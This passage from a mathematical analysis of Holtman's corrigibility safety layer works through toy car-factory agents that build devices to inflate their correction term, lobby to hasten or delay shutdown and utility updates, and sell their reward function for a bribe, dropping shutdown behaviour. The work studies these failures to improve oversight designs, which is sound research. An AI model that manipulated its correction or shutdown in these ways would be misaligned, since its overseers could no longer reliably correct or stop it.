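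The penalty from $R'$ makes the agents agree in the original example, but not in every state. An $R'$-agent expects to lose $10{,}000q$ through the fault, which is 2,000 in that example, so it chooses $d$ like the $R_S$-agent. However, it also chooses prevention when this means giving up between $9q$ and $10{,}000q$, which the $R_S$-agent would not do. Giving the $R_S$-agent the same penalty narrows the range of disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. That agent would give up as much as $10{,}009q$ for prevention and the $R'$-agent as much as $10{,}000q$, so they still disagree when prevention requires an amount in between.

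Holtman thought that proofs of exact equality probably needed some version of (C1). A weaker equivalence that still requires equal actions in every intact state would also fail in the two-step example, because the agents choose different actions in the first intact state.

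## Comparing two agents in the same world state

The equalities (D1.1), (D1.2) and (D5) compare agents with different functions in memory, and (C3) requires that nothing in the agents' surroundings react to that difference. Holtman found that an agent with the correction term $f_c$ can gain by breaking (C3). He solved this by comparing agents that have the same function in memory but act on it differently. Under this comparison, equality can hold even when both agents lose their reward function, so equality is a weaker guarantee of corrigibility than it appears.

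### Virtual self-sabotage

Holtman discovered the problem while working on his proof. He could not complete it without assuming that the universe behaves the same way whichever reward function the agent has, so he asked whether an agent could make this assumption false. An agent can do this by building a device that reads the reward function in its computing core and slows or stops electric car production if that function is $R_S$.

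The device affects only the correction term $f_c$. Just after the button press, this term subtracts the value that an $R_S$-agent would achieve in the same surroundings. The device would stop that imagined agent's production, so less is subtracted and the real agent's total rises. The device never stops real production, because the real agent has $R$ in its core both before and after the press.

In the endless version of the car factory, petrol production is worth 200 under $R'_N$ and electric production is worth 100 under $R_S$. The situation just after the press is therefore worth $100+(200-100)=200$ to the agent. If the device stops all electric production, the imagined $R_S$-agent can get at most 0, and the same situation is worth $100+(200-0)=300$.

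The agent now also wants the press to come early. Suppose the press is two steps away and lobbying would bring it forward by one step. With the device in place, waiting is worth $20+0.9\times20+0.81\times300=281$ and lobbying $18+0.9\times300=288$. Without the device, waiting is worth 200 and lobbying 198.

Holtman's simulated agents behave this way when they can interrupt production at step 3 to build the device. With a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent builds it and then lobbies twice, so the press comes at the end of step 5 instead of step 6. With a power of 1.5, the agent lobbies in the first two steps and builds the device in the third, and the press follows immediately.

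The shielding and noise generators described earlier are one remedy, because with them the agent would lose more on the device than it could gain from it. They only need to surround the computing core, since an $R$-agent and an $R_S$-agent act alike after the press. A device that detects $R'_N$ would be easier to build, since an $R'_N$-agent goes on making petrol cars, but such a device could only reduce the agent's compensation.

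Holtman was not satisfied with this remedy. An agent with an imperfect model of physics might wrongly predict that a detector would work through the shielding. It would then build the detector and get the full benefit, because the benefit exists only in its own calculation.

It is also hard to say what a constraint like (C3) requires of a real machine. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) uses a similar constraint for an agent that receives new reward functions through an input terminal. A sensor that reads the signal inside the computing core would violate the constraint, but one that reads the signal inside the terminal would not, even if the two signals always agree.

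### An agent that finds $R$ and acts on another function

Holtman's second remedy makes the detector logically impossible. He defines two maps on reward functions:

$$TN(r)=\begin{cases}R'_N & \text{if } r=R\\ r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad TS(r)=\begin{cases}R_S & \text{if } r=R\\ r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $T$ standing for either map, the new comparison agent chooses

$$\pi^{*T}_p(rx)=\operatorname*{pickargmax}_{a\in A}\sum_{sy}p(rx,a,sy)\big(T(r)(rx,sy)+\gamma V^T_p(T(r),sy)\big)$$

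It breaks ties in the same way as the other agents. $V^T_p$ is $V_p$ with the actions of $\pi^{*T}_p$ in place of those of $\pi^*_p$.

A $TS$-agent that finds $R$ in its memory acts as if it had found $R_S$. Its memory still contains $R$, so no detector can distinguish it from an $R$-agent. If it finds any other function, it acts on that function like an ordinary agent. The new correction term uses these agents:

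$$f_{cT}(rx)=V^{TN}_p(R'_N,rx)-V^{TS}_p(R_S,rx)$$

The old term $f_c$ replaces the function in memory with $R'_N$ or $R_S$ before it calculates anything. The new term leaves $r$ in place, so its value depends on which function the agent actually has. The three equalities become

$$\text{button just pressed in } x\ \Rightarrow\ \pi^*_p(Rx)=\pi^{*TS}_p(Rx)\tag{DD1.1}$$

$$\text{button pressed earlier in } x\ \Rightarrow\ \pi^*_p(Rx)=\pi^{*TS}_p(Rx)\tag{DD1.2}$$

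$$\text{button not pressed in } x\ \Rightarrow\ \pi^*_p(Rx)=\pi^{*TN}_p(Rx)\tag{DD5}$$

Both sides now refer to the same world state $Rx$. Holtman's proof needs only one constraint, which for all $x$ requires

$$\pi^*_p(Rx),\ \pi^{*TN}_p(Rx),\ \pi^{*TS}_p(Rx)\ \in\ dntu(x)\tag{CC1}$$

This is the preservation constraint for the new set of agents. The proof expands and substitutes as before, but every probability already has the form $p(Rx,a,Ry)$ for both agents. (C3) is therefore unnecessary, because the proof doesn't need to exchange one agent's physics for another's. (C2) is also unnecessary, because the reward functions always take the same pair of states as input.

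Holtman notes that these equalities are harder to interpret than the old ones. An $R_S$-agent is a machine with the shutdown function installed, and people can judge whether they would accept its behaviour. A $TS$-agent has $R$ installed and treats it as $R_S$. If the agent loses $R$, it acts on whatever function replaces $R$, and its definition does not guarantee that this behaviour is acceptable.

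### The equalities without (CC1)

For the agent with $f_{cT}$, all three equalities can hold without (CC1), provided that the universe has a last time step and a lost function never turns back into $R$. Holtman expected exact equality to need a constraint like (CC1). The following proof is not in Holtman's paper, and no referee has checked it.

We assume that every reward function other than $R$ is a fixed table of scores. The $TN$- and $TS$-agents never use $R$'s scores, because they replace $R$ with $R'_N$ or $R_S$. We can therefore calculate their behaviour first, then $f_{cT}$, and then the scores of $R$, so the definition is not circular. The proof works backwards from the last step and includes every branch, even those where the agent loses its function.

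The claim is that $\pi^*_p$ and $\pi^{*TS}_p$ choose the same action in every state $rx$ that follows a press, whatever $r$ is. Suppose they do so in every state after $rx$.

- If $r\neq R$, both agents maximise $r$. They expect the same behaviour from all their successors, so they give each action the same value.
- If $r=R$, one agent scores its future by $R$ and the other by $R_S$. These functions give the same scores after the press, even to the actions of a successor with a different function. Each action again has the same value for both agents.

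The agents break ties by the same rule, so they choose the same action, which proves (DD1.2). It also gives $V_p(R,sy)=V^{TS}_p(R_S,sy)$ for every function $s$ that the agent might end up with.

**Just after the press.** The value of action $a$ to the $R$-agent is

$$\sum_{sy}p(Rx,a,sy)\big(R_S(Rx,sy)+f_{cT}(Rx)+\gamma V_p(R,sy)\big)$$

$$=f_{cT}(Rx)+\sum_{sy}p(Rx,a,sy)\big(R_S(Rx,sy)+\gamma V^{TS}_p(R_S,sy)\big)$$

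The sum in the second line is the value of $a$ to the $TS$-agent. The correction term does not depend on $a$ or $sy$, and the probabilities add up to 1 because the sum includes all branches. Both agents therefore rank the actions in the same order, which proves (DD1.1).

We also need the value of this situation when the agent has already lost $R$ and has some other function $r$. An agent with $r\neq R$ acts the same way under $\pi^*_p$ and $\pi^{*TS}_p$, so it earns $V^{TS}_p(R_S,rx)$ as scored by $R_S$. For every $r$, including $R$,

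$$V_p(R,rx)=V^{TS}_p(R_S,rx)+f_{cT}(rx)=V^{TN}_p(R'_N,rx)$$

Holtman's version of this result covers only $r=R$. It extends to the other functions because $f_{cT}$ uses the function that is actually in memory.

Suppose that $V_p(R,sy)=V^{TN}_p(R'_N,sy)$ for every possible next state $sy$. In state $Rx$, before the press, the function $R$ scores the current step by $R'_N$, so the $R$-agent and the $TN$-agent give every action the same value. This proves (DD5) for $Rx$ and shows that $V_p(R,Rx)=V^{TN}_p(R'_N,Rx)$.

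To continue backwards, the same equality of values must hold in a state $sx$ with $s\neq R$. Both sides score the current step by $R'_N$, but the agent in $sx$ must also behave the same way in both calculations. If its function can never turn back into $R$, the map $TN$ changes nothing from this point on, and the behaviour is the same. In symbols, the condition is

$$p(sx,a,Ry)=0\quad\text{for all } s\neq R \text{ and all } x,a,y$$

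which completes the proof. $\square$

Without this condition, (DD5) can fail. Suppose there are three steps and the press comes at the end of step 2. Somebody offers the agent one extra petrol car in step 1 if it accepts another function $s$ for step 2, after which $R$ returns. The $s$-agent builds ten petrol cars in step 2 and can also wreck the petrol line. It wants to prevent petrol production in step 3, but prefers to leave the line alone if no petrol cars will be built then anyway.

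The $R$-agent calculates that the restored agent would obey the button and build electric cars, so the $s$-agent would leave the line intact. Accepting the offer is worth $22+0.9\times20+0.81\times20=56.2$ and refusing is worth 54.2, so the $R$-agent accepts. The $TN$-agent calculates that the restored agent would build petrol cars, so the $s$-agent would wreck the line. This lowers the value of accepting to $22+0.9\times20+0.81\times10=48.1$, so the $TN$-agent refuses.

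When the condition holds, the new comparison removes the disagreement in the earlier two-step example of a memory fault. A $TS$-agent has $R$ in memory, so the fault affects it in the same way as the $R$-agent. Both value $e$ at 19 and $d$ at 18, so both choose $e$.

The equalities also hold in a universe with the Unstoppable Weasel, as long as the scrambled function never becomes $R$ again. The proof does not automatically extend to an endless universe. Successors with different goals are in effect playing a game against each other, and if that game has no last move, the formulas can have more than one solution.

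### Selling the reward function

Since the equalities do not require (CC1), they can hold for agents that give up their reward function on purpose. The next example, also new, has two time steps. The button is unpressed during step 1 and is pressed at the end of that step, whatever the agent does. In step 1, the Bribal Cat offers the agent one extra petrol car, worth 2, if it changes its reward function. The table gives the value of step 2 under the original $R$, first with the old correction term and then with the new one.

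| Function in step 2 | Production in step 2 | Value with $f_c$ | Value with $f_{cT}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ | 10 electric cars | $10+10=20$ | $10+10=20$ |
| $R'_N$ | 10 petrol cars | $-20+10=-10$ | $-20+40=20$ |
| $R$ with its correction term set to zero | 10 electric cars | $10+10=20$ | $10+0=10$ |

In each sum, the first number is the score by $R_S$ and the second is the correction term. If the agent has become an $R'_N$-agent, $f_{cT}$ is $20-(-20)=40$, because ten petrol cars are worth 20 by $R'_N$ and −20 by $R_S$.

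Suppose the Cat asks the agent to replace $R$ with $R'_N$, which contains no shutdown behaviour. The agent with $f_c$ values refusal at $20+0.9\times20=38$ and acceptance at $22+0.9\times(-10)=13$, so it refuses. The agent with $f_{cT}$ also values refusal at 38, but it values acceptance at $22+0.9\times20=40$, so it accepts. Its comparison agent, the $TN$-agent, calculates the same values and also accepts. (DD5) holds. After the button is pressed, both agents ignore it and build petrol cars. (DD1.1) also holds, because it only applies to agents that still have $R$.

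If the Cat instead asks the agent to set its correction term to zero, the successor still obeys the button. The agent with $f_{cT}$ values this offer at $22+0.9\times10=31$ and refuses. It would therefore give up its shutdown behaviour for a car, but would not accept a car for a rewrite that preserves that behaviour.

This happens because $f_{cT}$ compensates the agent for whatever its successor does after the press. With $f_c$, the agent subtracts a fixed amount, the value that a proper $R_S$-agent would achieve, so it loses the difference if its successor behaves badly by $R_S$ and achieves less. With $f_{cT}$, it subtracts the value that its actual successor will achieve by $R_S$, so it loses nothing if that successor behaves badly.

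Holtman's proof that his agent has an incentive to protect $R_S$ is for $f_c$. He concludes by the same reasoning as before that the agent with $f_{cT}$ meets all six desiderata when (CC1) holds. But that reasoning relies partly on the incentive to protect $R_S$ to establish desideratum 4, and the agent in this example no longer has that incentive.

He does observe that a $TN$-agent is indifferent between having $R$ and $R'_N$ in memory, and that it keeps $R$ only because of the tie-breaking rule. By the proof above, the $R$-agent is also indifferent between the two functions before the press, as long as nothing else reacts to the change in its memory. The tie-breaking rule may therefore be all that preserves the shutdown behaviour of the agent with $f_{cT}$, and any bribe above zero overrides that rule.

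A penalty of 10,000 for changing its utility function, as in Holtman's $R'$, would restore some of the $R$-agent's protection. The Cat would then have to offer more than 5,000 petrol cars to turn it into an $R'_N$-agent. A $TN$-agent without this penalty would still accept a single car, so the equality (DD5) would fail, and the penalized agent would be the more corrigible one.

### Lobbying for other reasons

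An agent can also satisfy the equalities, keep its reward function and still try to influence the people who correct it. Holtman's example is the agent that receives new reward functions through an input terminal. In the model, this agent never loses its reward function in the sense that (CC1) excludes, because the outer function that reads the terminal never changes. A balancing term compensates the agent for each update, just as $f_c$ compensates it for the button press.

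Holtman proves that the corrigible agent always chooses the same next action as an agent in the same world state that will keep its current utility function forever. In the basic car factory, where people eventually update the utility function to favour electric cars, the agent never lobbies. In a second version, people also respond if the update does not seem to work. After three steps of unexpected petrol car production, they conclude that the system is faulty and attack the factory, permanently disabling the machinery for petrol cars.

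The real agent never provokes this attack, because it switches to electric cars as soon as the update arrives. But the balancing term compensates it with the value that an agent with the old utility function would achieve, and that agent would keep building petrol cars until the attack. This compensation is less than the value of continuing without an update, so the agent has a reason to delay the update.

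A simplified calculation, not in Holtman's paper, shows the size of this effect in the endless factory if nobody can delay the attack. The agent with the old function would earn 20 in each of three steps and 10 in every later step:

$$20+18+16.2+0.9^3\times100=127.1$$

Suppose the update will follow the current step and lobbying would delay it by one step. Not lobbying is worth $20+0.9\times127.1\approx134.4$, and lobbying is worth $18+0.9\times(20+0.9\times127.1)\approx139.0$. Without the attack, the agent would lose 2 by lobbying.

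In Holtman's simulations, the imagined agent can also lobby to delay the attack. The real agent lobbies at powers from 0.4 to 0.8, but not at 0.3 or below, nor at 1, 2 or 5. Judging by the imagined futures in these runs, the incentive disappears at high power because the imagined agent can delay the attack until the factory is about to close, or prevent it altogether, so the compensation is nearly complete. Holtman finds it encouraging that the balancing term works better for the more powerful agents.

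He doubts that any design could remove the remaining incentive in every real situation. He accepts this limitation because nobody can build a sensor that reliably detects manipulation. A sensor might detect a robot restraining a person on the way to the input terminal, and a penalty could discourage this, but it would cover only one kind of manipulation.

### What the formal property leaves out

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a more general objection to Holtman's work in an online discussion in 2021. He had read about six pages of the first paper and was responding mainly to its abstract, which describes a safety layer that adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced agents. Turner thought Holtman was using "corrigible" for agents that satisfy a formal property, which might match corrigible behaviour in certain situations. Turner was interested in a way of thinking that gives an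 agent no reason to control people or avoid being switched off. Such an agent would defer to people because it understood that its own motives might be flawed.

Holtman replied that Turner's description was broadly correct. Holtman's paper uses "corrigible" both in the ordinary sense and as shorthand for the six desiderata, which he considered normal in mathematical writing. He said the layer was meant to lower the risk of failure under stated conditions, and that nobody could prove perfect safety in every possible universe.

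They also disagreed about how the agent should interpret a button press. Turner asked how an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 could tell whether a person had pressed the button or a rock had fallen on it. Holtman answered that it doesn't need to, because his agent should stop after any press. He would rather accept an occasional accidental shutdown than rely on a trained system to distinguish people from rocks in an emergency.

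The sale to the Cat is consistent with Holtman's reply, since it happens in a universe that violates (CC1). The lobbying case gives Turner more support, because the agent manipulates people to delay a correction even though it keeps its reward function and the proof applies in full. Hudson goes further and writes that the existing literature contains no goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives.

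## Equal until one agent loses its reward function

An $R$-agent and an $R_S$-agent can choose different actions while both still have their original functions, because losing those functions would have different consequences for them. A relation that allows for losses therefore has to ignore part of the agents' behaviour. Holtman suggested ignoring whatever happens after one of the agents fails to protect its reward function. This suggestion has several possible readings, and under the most literal one, very different agents are equivalent.

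### The suggestion and its reception

Holtman makes the suggestion in an appendix, after the proofs for the agent with $f_{cT}$. He writes that without (C1) and (CC1), a proof would "probably" have to begin with a weaker equivalence between the agents. He gives the example of expanding $\pi^*_p(Rx)$ and $\pi^{*TS}_p(Rx)$ and looking for "the same formulas" on every world line, but only until either agent fails to protect its function. He does not define the relation further or prove anything about it.

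He was right to write "probably", because exact equality can hold without (CC1) for the two agents in his example if the universe has a last time step and a lost function never turns back into $R$. A weaker relation could still help with these agents in other universes, and with the $R$-agent and the $R_S$-agent, which can disagree within two steps.

Holtman adds that he had made only a shallow search for existing definitions of such a relation, and that the question seemed to be open. No later paper or post seems to have taken up the suggestion. The discussion below *New paper* is about kinds of corrigibility and about trained systems. Hudson takes a different approach, in which agents can reject updates without penalty and a transformed goal then leads them to take the same actions without rejecting any updates. Thorstad doesn't address the question, because he treats the repair and preservation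 of safety measures as outside his scope.

In later forum comments, Holtman recommends starting with a different paper of his, on counterfactual planning, whose agents are capable of less self-modification. He no longer fully supports his earlier claim that the 2015 design failed partly because its utility function was outside the universe. He now thinks it failed because it used a conditional probability where it needed a counterfactual. He last did a comprehensive search for mathematical papers on corrigibility in 2019.

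In the same comments, he considers the technical side of corrigibility mostly solved and remarks that people can always break a safety design by inventing a suitable environment. The Unstoppable Weasel may be such an invention. But the two-step example needs only a memory fault and two agents that store their rules in different places, so the problem does not depend on a contrived enemy.

### Three readings

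Holtman's wording does not specify what has to be the same or where the comparison ends. The readings below and the results about them in this section are not in his paper.

- (F) The formulas agree. On every branch where the agents still have their original functions, the two expansions contain the same probabilities and the same rewards.
- (A) The actions agree. The agents choose the same action in every intact state.
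- (P) The actions agree until one of the agents first acts to protect its function.

Reading F is closest to the text, which refers to formulas. After the button press, (C2) and (C3) are enough to establish F for an $R$-agent and an $R_S$-agent. (C3) makes the probabilities equal, and (C2) makes the rewards equal because $R$ assigns these steps their $R_S$ rewards. Both constraints apply only to steps in which the agents keep their reward functions, but F covers only those steps, so it doesn't need (C1).

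Reading A is barely a weakening. (D1.2) compares the actions in $Rx$ and $R_Sx$, which are both intact states, so after the press A requires the same thing as (D1.2). We could limit A to states that the agents can reach without a loss, but that would exclude little more than the states in which an agent has lost its function and regained it. A is better seen as the result to prove. Together with (C3), it ensures that every history without a loss is equally likely with either agent.

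Reading P ends the comparison as soon as protection becomes an issue. In the two-step example, this happens in the first step, when the $R_S$-agent chooses $d$ to prevent the loss, so there is no earlier step in which to compare the agents. P holds, but it would also hold if the $R$-agent had demolished the factory in that step. Ending the comparison when an agent fails to protect its function doesn't help, because the $R$-agent fails to protect its function in the same step by choosing $e$.

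P can also fail before either agent has protected its function or put it at risk. With the Bribal Cat and a lobbying power of 1.5, the $R$-agent lobbies for an earlier press from the first step, but an $R'_N$-agent does not. At a power of 2, the same lobbying makes the press come so early that the $R$-agent never sells its function. A formal version of P would have to specify whether lobbying counts as protection in that case.

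### What happens on the lost branches

F does not imply A. Let $Q_r(x,a)$ be the value that an agent with the function $r$ gives to action $a$ in surroundings $x$. We can split it into two parts:

$$Q_r(x,a)=\underbrace{\sum_{y}p(rx,a,ry)\,G_r(rx,ry)}_{\text{function intact after this step}}+\underbrace{\sum_{sy:\,s\neq r}p(rx,a,sy)\,G_r(rx,sy)}_{\text{function lost in this step}}$$

(C1) allowed Holtman to discard the second sum. F doesn't constrain this sum, but the agent still includes it when it compares actions. In the two-step example, the parts are as follows:

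| Agent and action | Function intact | Function lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$-agent, $e$ | $0.8\times(10+9)=15.2$ | $0.2\times(10+9)=3.8$ | 19 |
| $R_S$-agent, $e$ | $0.8\times(10+9)=15.2$ | $0.2\times(10+0)=2$ | 17.2 |
| Either agent, $d$ | $9+9=18$ | 0 | 18 |

The agents agree on everything in the column for the intact function, so F holds. They still choose different actions because the $R$-agent expects 1.8 more than the $R_S$-agent from the branch where it loses its function.

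Holtman's proof of (D5) also stops an expansion early, at the button press, where (E1.1) gives both agents the same value. Stopping at a loss requires a similar result about the states after the loss. The proof without (CC1) provides this result for the agents in his suggestion, because it shows that $V_p(R,sy)=V^{TS}_p(R_S,sy)$ after the press for every function $s$ that could replace $R$.

For the $R$-agent and the $R_S$-agent, there is a result of this kind in Holtman's proof that his agent has an incentive to protect $R_S$. Suppose that a change turns $R_S$ into $R_S^\Delta$, and that the same change inside $R$ turns $R$ into $R^\Delta$. If the button was pressed at an earlier step, then

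$$V_p(R,R^\Delta x)=V_p(R_S,R_S^\Delta x)\tag{E1.2Δ}$$

provided that the changed agents satisfy their own versions of (C1), (C2) and (C3). This leads to a case in which exact equality survives a loss. Suppose that every possible change affects both agents in this parallel way and with the same probability, and that both functions give the same score to the step in which it happens. The sums for the lost branches are then equal too, so the agents choose the same actions after the press even though (C1) fails. The fault in the two-step example is not parallel, because it disables the $R_S$-agent and leaves the $R$-agent's production as it was.

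We could instead change the agents so that they ignore the lost branches. F would then imply A, and in the example both agents would choose $d$, which is worth 18 against 15.2. But such an agent assigns zero value to everything on a lost branch. If it expects positive rewards, it will give up too much to protect its reward function. If it expects only negative rewards after a press, it will have an incentive to get rid of its reward function, which would also remove the shutdown behaviour.

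A loss can cause trouble before the press even if it is still several steps away. Let the two steps of the example be the first two after the press. The correction term $f_c$ then subtracts 18, the value that an $R_S$-agent would achieve. The real agent will achieve 19, so by its own function the press leaves it better off by 1 than an $R'_N$-agent in the same surroundings. Suppose that, without a press, the fault affects an $R$-agent and an $R'_N$-agent in the same way. One step before the press, the $R$-agent would then give up to $0.9\times1=0.9$ in reward to have the button pressed rather than never pressed, while an $R'_N$-agent would give up nothing. Both agents have the same rewards and probabilities before the press, so the difference comes entirely from what they expect after it.

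### When equal formulas lead to equal actions

F does imply A if the lost branches matter little compared with the differences between the actions. Take a universe with a last time step in which F holds after the press. Suppose that in every intact state after the press, the lost branches shift the value of each action by at most $\varepsilon$ between the agents:

$$|Q_R(x,a)-Q_{R_S}(x,a)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every action } a$$

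Suppose also that the $R$-agent's best action $a^*$ leads every other action by more than $2\varepsilon$. The $R_S$-agent then chooses $a^*$ too, because for every other action $a$

$$Q_{R_S}(x,a^*)\ \ge\ Q_R(x,a^*)-\varepsilon\ >\ Q_R(x,a)+\varepsilon\ \ge\ Q_{R_S}(x,a)$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ has to cover losses at later steps as well as the current one. F rules out any other source of disagreement. At the last step, the intact parts of the two values are identical. At any earlier step, if the agents will choose alike in all later intact states, they expect the same rewards for as long as their functions remain intact, so any difference between their values must come from branches where a function is lost.

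In the two-step example, the $R$-agent values $e$ at 19 and $d$ at 18, so $e$ leads by 1. If the chance of loss is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the $R_S$-agent values $e$ at $10+0.9\times0.98\times10=18.82$. The shift is 0.18, and twice that is 0.36, which is less than 1, so both agents choose $e$. With a 0.2 chance of loss, the shift is 1.8, the condition fails, and the agents choose differently, as shown earlier.

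The agents can also agree when the condition fails. At a 0.1 chance of loss, the shift is 0.9 and twice that is more than the lead, yet the $R_S$-agent values $e$ at 18.1 and still chooses it. We need the factor of 2 only because a loss could lower one action's value and raise another's. If it lowered $e$ by 0.6 and raised $d$ by 0.6, the values would be 18.4 and 18.6, and the agent would switch to $d$. A shift that is the same for every action, like $f_c$ just after the press, doesn't affect the choice, so we can subtract it before measuring $\varepsilon$.

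The condition fails for the agents in Holtman's suggestion in the example where the agent gives up $R$ for one step and then gets it back. The $R$-agent values acceptance at 56.2 and refusal at 54.2, so acceptance leads by 2. The $TN$-agent values acceptance at 48.1, a shift of 8.1. This shift is larger than the lead, and the agents choose differently.

A small chance of loss does not guarantee a small $\varepsilon$ if the consequences last. Suppose the factory runs forever, the choice between $e$ and $d$ comes up in every step, and an $R_S$-agent that loses its function never earns anything again. An $R_S$-agent that always prevents the loss earns 9 per step, worth $9/(1-0.9)=90$. By skipping prevention once, it gains 1 and puts $0.9\times90=81$ at risk, so it skips prevention only if the chance of loss is below $1/81$, or about 0.012. The $R$-agent always skips prevention. At a chance of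 0.02, the agents therefore disagree here, although they agree in the two-step example.

The condition also depends on the best action having a lead over the alternatives. Corrigible agents are a difficult case because the correction term is meant to make them indifferent to the button press. If pressing or disabling the button has no effect on car production, Holtman's agent has no preference either way. The lead is then zero, so even a tiny difference in what the agents expect after a loss can determine which action they choose.

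His physical remedy of making these actions use up resources makes ordinary production worth more than lobbying. In the endless factory without faults, the agent with $f_c$ values ordinary production at 200 and lobbying at 198, so it won't lobby as long as lost branches shift each value by less than 1. For instance, an agent that expected to gain 0.9 from an earlier press would still lose 1.1 overall by giving up a petrol car to lobby for it.

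### An agent that gives up its function at once

A proof along the lines of F and the $2\varepsilon$ condition compares the agents in all intact states. Holtman's wording also allows a much weaker relation, in which the comparison ends permanently when one agent fails. Two agents are *equal until failure* if they choose the same action in every step before either takes an action that could change its own reward function.

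An agent that gives up its reward function in the first step is equal until failure to every agent, because there is no earlier step in which they could differ. It would count as equivalent both to a factory agent that obeys the button and to one that ignores it. P has the same defect for an agent that begins by backing up its reward function. P ends the comparison at the first act of protection, so this agent is equivalent to every agent.

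The relation is therefore not transitive. If it were, the obedient and disobedient agents would be equivalent to each other, because each is equivalent to the agent that gives up at once. An equivalence relation in the mathematical sense must be transitive, so equality until failure isn't one.

This can happen with agents that are not designed to give up. Suppose the Cat offers six petrol cars just before step 3, and lobbying power is 0.6. The table compares Holtman's $R$-agent, his $R'$-agent, which is penalised 10,000 for any change to its reward function, and an $R'_N$-agent. The entries for the $R'_N$-agent are derived from its reward function with $g=0$, not taken from his simulations.

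| Agent | Steps 1 and 2 | Step 3 | After the button press |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R'$-agent | Builds petrol cars | Refuses the bribe | Builds electric cars |
| $R$-agent | Builds petrol cars | Gives up $f_c$ for the bribe | Builds electric cars, after lobbying to delay the press |
| $R'_N$-agent | Builds petrol cars | Takes the bribe with its function intact | Builds petrol cars |

The $R$-agent is equal until failure to both of the others, since all three build petrol cars until the $R$-agent gives up its reward function in step 3. The $R'$-agent and the $R'_N$-agent are not equal until failure to each other. Neither ever risks losing its reward function, so they would have to behave the same throughout. They differ in step 3, and only the $R'$-agent obeys the button after it is pressed.

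A designer who relied on this relation could not chain safety proofs together. Suppose engineers have found that a new agent is equal to last year's model under this relation, and that last year's model is equal to an agent whose behaviour people accept. Exact equality would imply that the new agent's behaviour is acceptable too, but equality until failure does not, because last year's model may have failed early in both comparisons. The relation is also easier to satisfy the sooner an agent fails, so using it alone would favour fragile designs.

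### Fixing the end of the comparison in advance

Both defects disappear if the end of the comparison doesn't depend on the agents. We can choose a set $T$ of surroundings and require the agents to take the same action in every $x$ that the universe can reach before it enters $T$. With (C3), this set of states is the same for all the agents. If one agent acts like a second in all of these states, and the second acts like a third, then the first acts like the third. If an agent gives up its function before the universe enters $T$, the comparison still continues until the universe does.

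If $T$ contains every state from the Cat's appearance onwards, the three agents in the table are equivalent. This means only that they all build petrol cars in steps 1 and 2. At a lobbying power of 1.5, the $R$-agent and the $R'_N$-agent are not equivalent, which is correct because the $R$-agent is already lobbying in those steps.

A more general choice uses Holtman's set $dntu(x)$, which contains the actions certain to leave the reward function unchanged. Let $T$ be the set of states where $dntu(x)$ is empty, so no action guarantees that the agent keeps its function. The comparison then covers every loss that the agent could have avoided. It continues after the Cat appears, because the agent can refuse the offer, so the sale in step 3 counts as a difference. It also covers the first step of the two-step example, because $d$ is safe there, so the agents' disagreement at that step counts too.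 It ends just before the Weasel's attack, which no agent can prevent.

This definition does not prove that any two agents satisfy the relation. An agent that knows about the Weasel will plan for what happens after the attack, so two agents that expect different results may act differently long before it. A proof would have to rule this out using parallel changes, a sufficient lead or some other result about the lost branches.

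The choice of $T$ also depends on losses being completely avoidable most of the time. Real hardware always has some small chance of failing, whatever the agent does. In a model that includes this chance, $dntu(x)$ is empty from the start, and the comparison ends before the first step. For the comparison to cover such an agent, $T$ would have to leave out states in which the unavoidable chance of loss is below some limit. The agents could then lose their functions during the comparison, and a small chance at each step can add up to a large one over many steps.

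## Bounding the difference by the probability of loss

Suppose an agent has a small chance of losing its reward function at each step and can't remove that chance. We can still bound how far its behaviour differs from a comparison agent's. If the two agents act alike until a loss, only histories that contain a loss can differ, so the difference can't exceed the probability of a loss. Cryptographers have used this argument since the 1990s.

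### Games that are identical until something goes wrong

To prove a cipher secure, cryptographers describe an attack as a game with random moves, in which the attacker wins if a certain event occurs. They then change the game in small steps until the attacker's chance of winning is easy to calculate. If each change barely affects that chance, the calculated chance is close to the one in the original game.

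Some changes have no effect at all unless a rare failure occurs, for example if the attacker forges a message. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, handles these changes with what he calls the difference lemma. Let $A$, $B$ and $F$ be events such that $A$ without $F$ is the same event as $B$ without $F$. Then

$$|\Pr[A]-\Pr[B]|\le \Pr[F]$$

For the proof, split each probability into the part with $F$ and the part without it:

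$$|\Pr[A]-\Pr[B]|=|\Pr[A\wedge F]+\Pr[A\wedge\neg F]-\Pr[B\wedge F]-\Pr[B\wedge\neg F]|$$

The two parts without $F$ are equal and cancel. This leaves $|\Pr[A\wedge F]-\Pr[B\wedge F]|$. Both numbers lie between 0 and $\Pr[F]$, so they differ by at most $\Pr[F]$. $\square$

Shoup considers the lemma completely trivial, but so common in proofs that it deserves a name. He also gives a version for two separate random processes with failure events $F_1$ and $F_2$. If $\Pr[A\wedge\neg F_1]=\Pr[B\wedge\neg F_2]$ and $\Pr[F_1]=\Pr[F_2]$, then $\Pr[A]$ and $\Pr[B]$ differ by at most $\Pr[F_1]$.

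Bellare and Rogaway, in *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*, write the games as programs. Each program contains a flag called *bad*, which stays true once it becomes true. Two programs are "identical-until-bad" if their code differs only in what they do immediately after setting the flag. Their fundamental lemma states that an attacker's chance of giving a particular answer differs between two such programs by at most the probability that the flag becomes true.

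Being identical until bad is an equivalence relation, unlike the relation in which a comparison ends as soon as either agent fails. All the programs set the flag at the same points in their shared code, so failing early doesn't exempt a program from comparison. Bellare and Rogaway write that "After bad is set, nothing matters", because changing what a program does after the flag is set can't change how likely it is to set the flag. We can therefore use any of the programs to calculate the probability of failure.

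Agents that plan can act differently before a loss even if they differ only in what happens after it. In the two-step example of a memory fault, the $R$-agent and the $R_S$-agent differ only in this way, so only the $R_S$-agent gives up production to prevent a loss. A proof about agents must therefore include the premise that they act alike before a loss.

### Applying the lemma to agents

These works are about ciphers, and the following application to agents does not come from them. Take an $R$-agent and an $R_S$-agent that start in the same surroundings after the button press. Suppose they choose the same action in every intact state, which is reading A, and that (C3) holds. Then for any event $E$ in their surroundings during the first $T$ steps,

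$$|P_R(E)-P_{R_S}(E)|\le P(\text{loss by step }T)$$

To prove this, consider a history $x_0,x_1,\dots,x_T$ in which the agent never loses its function. Both agents take the same actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ along it, and by (C3)

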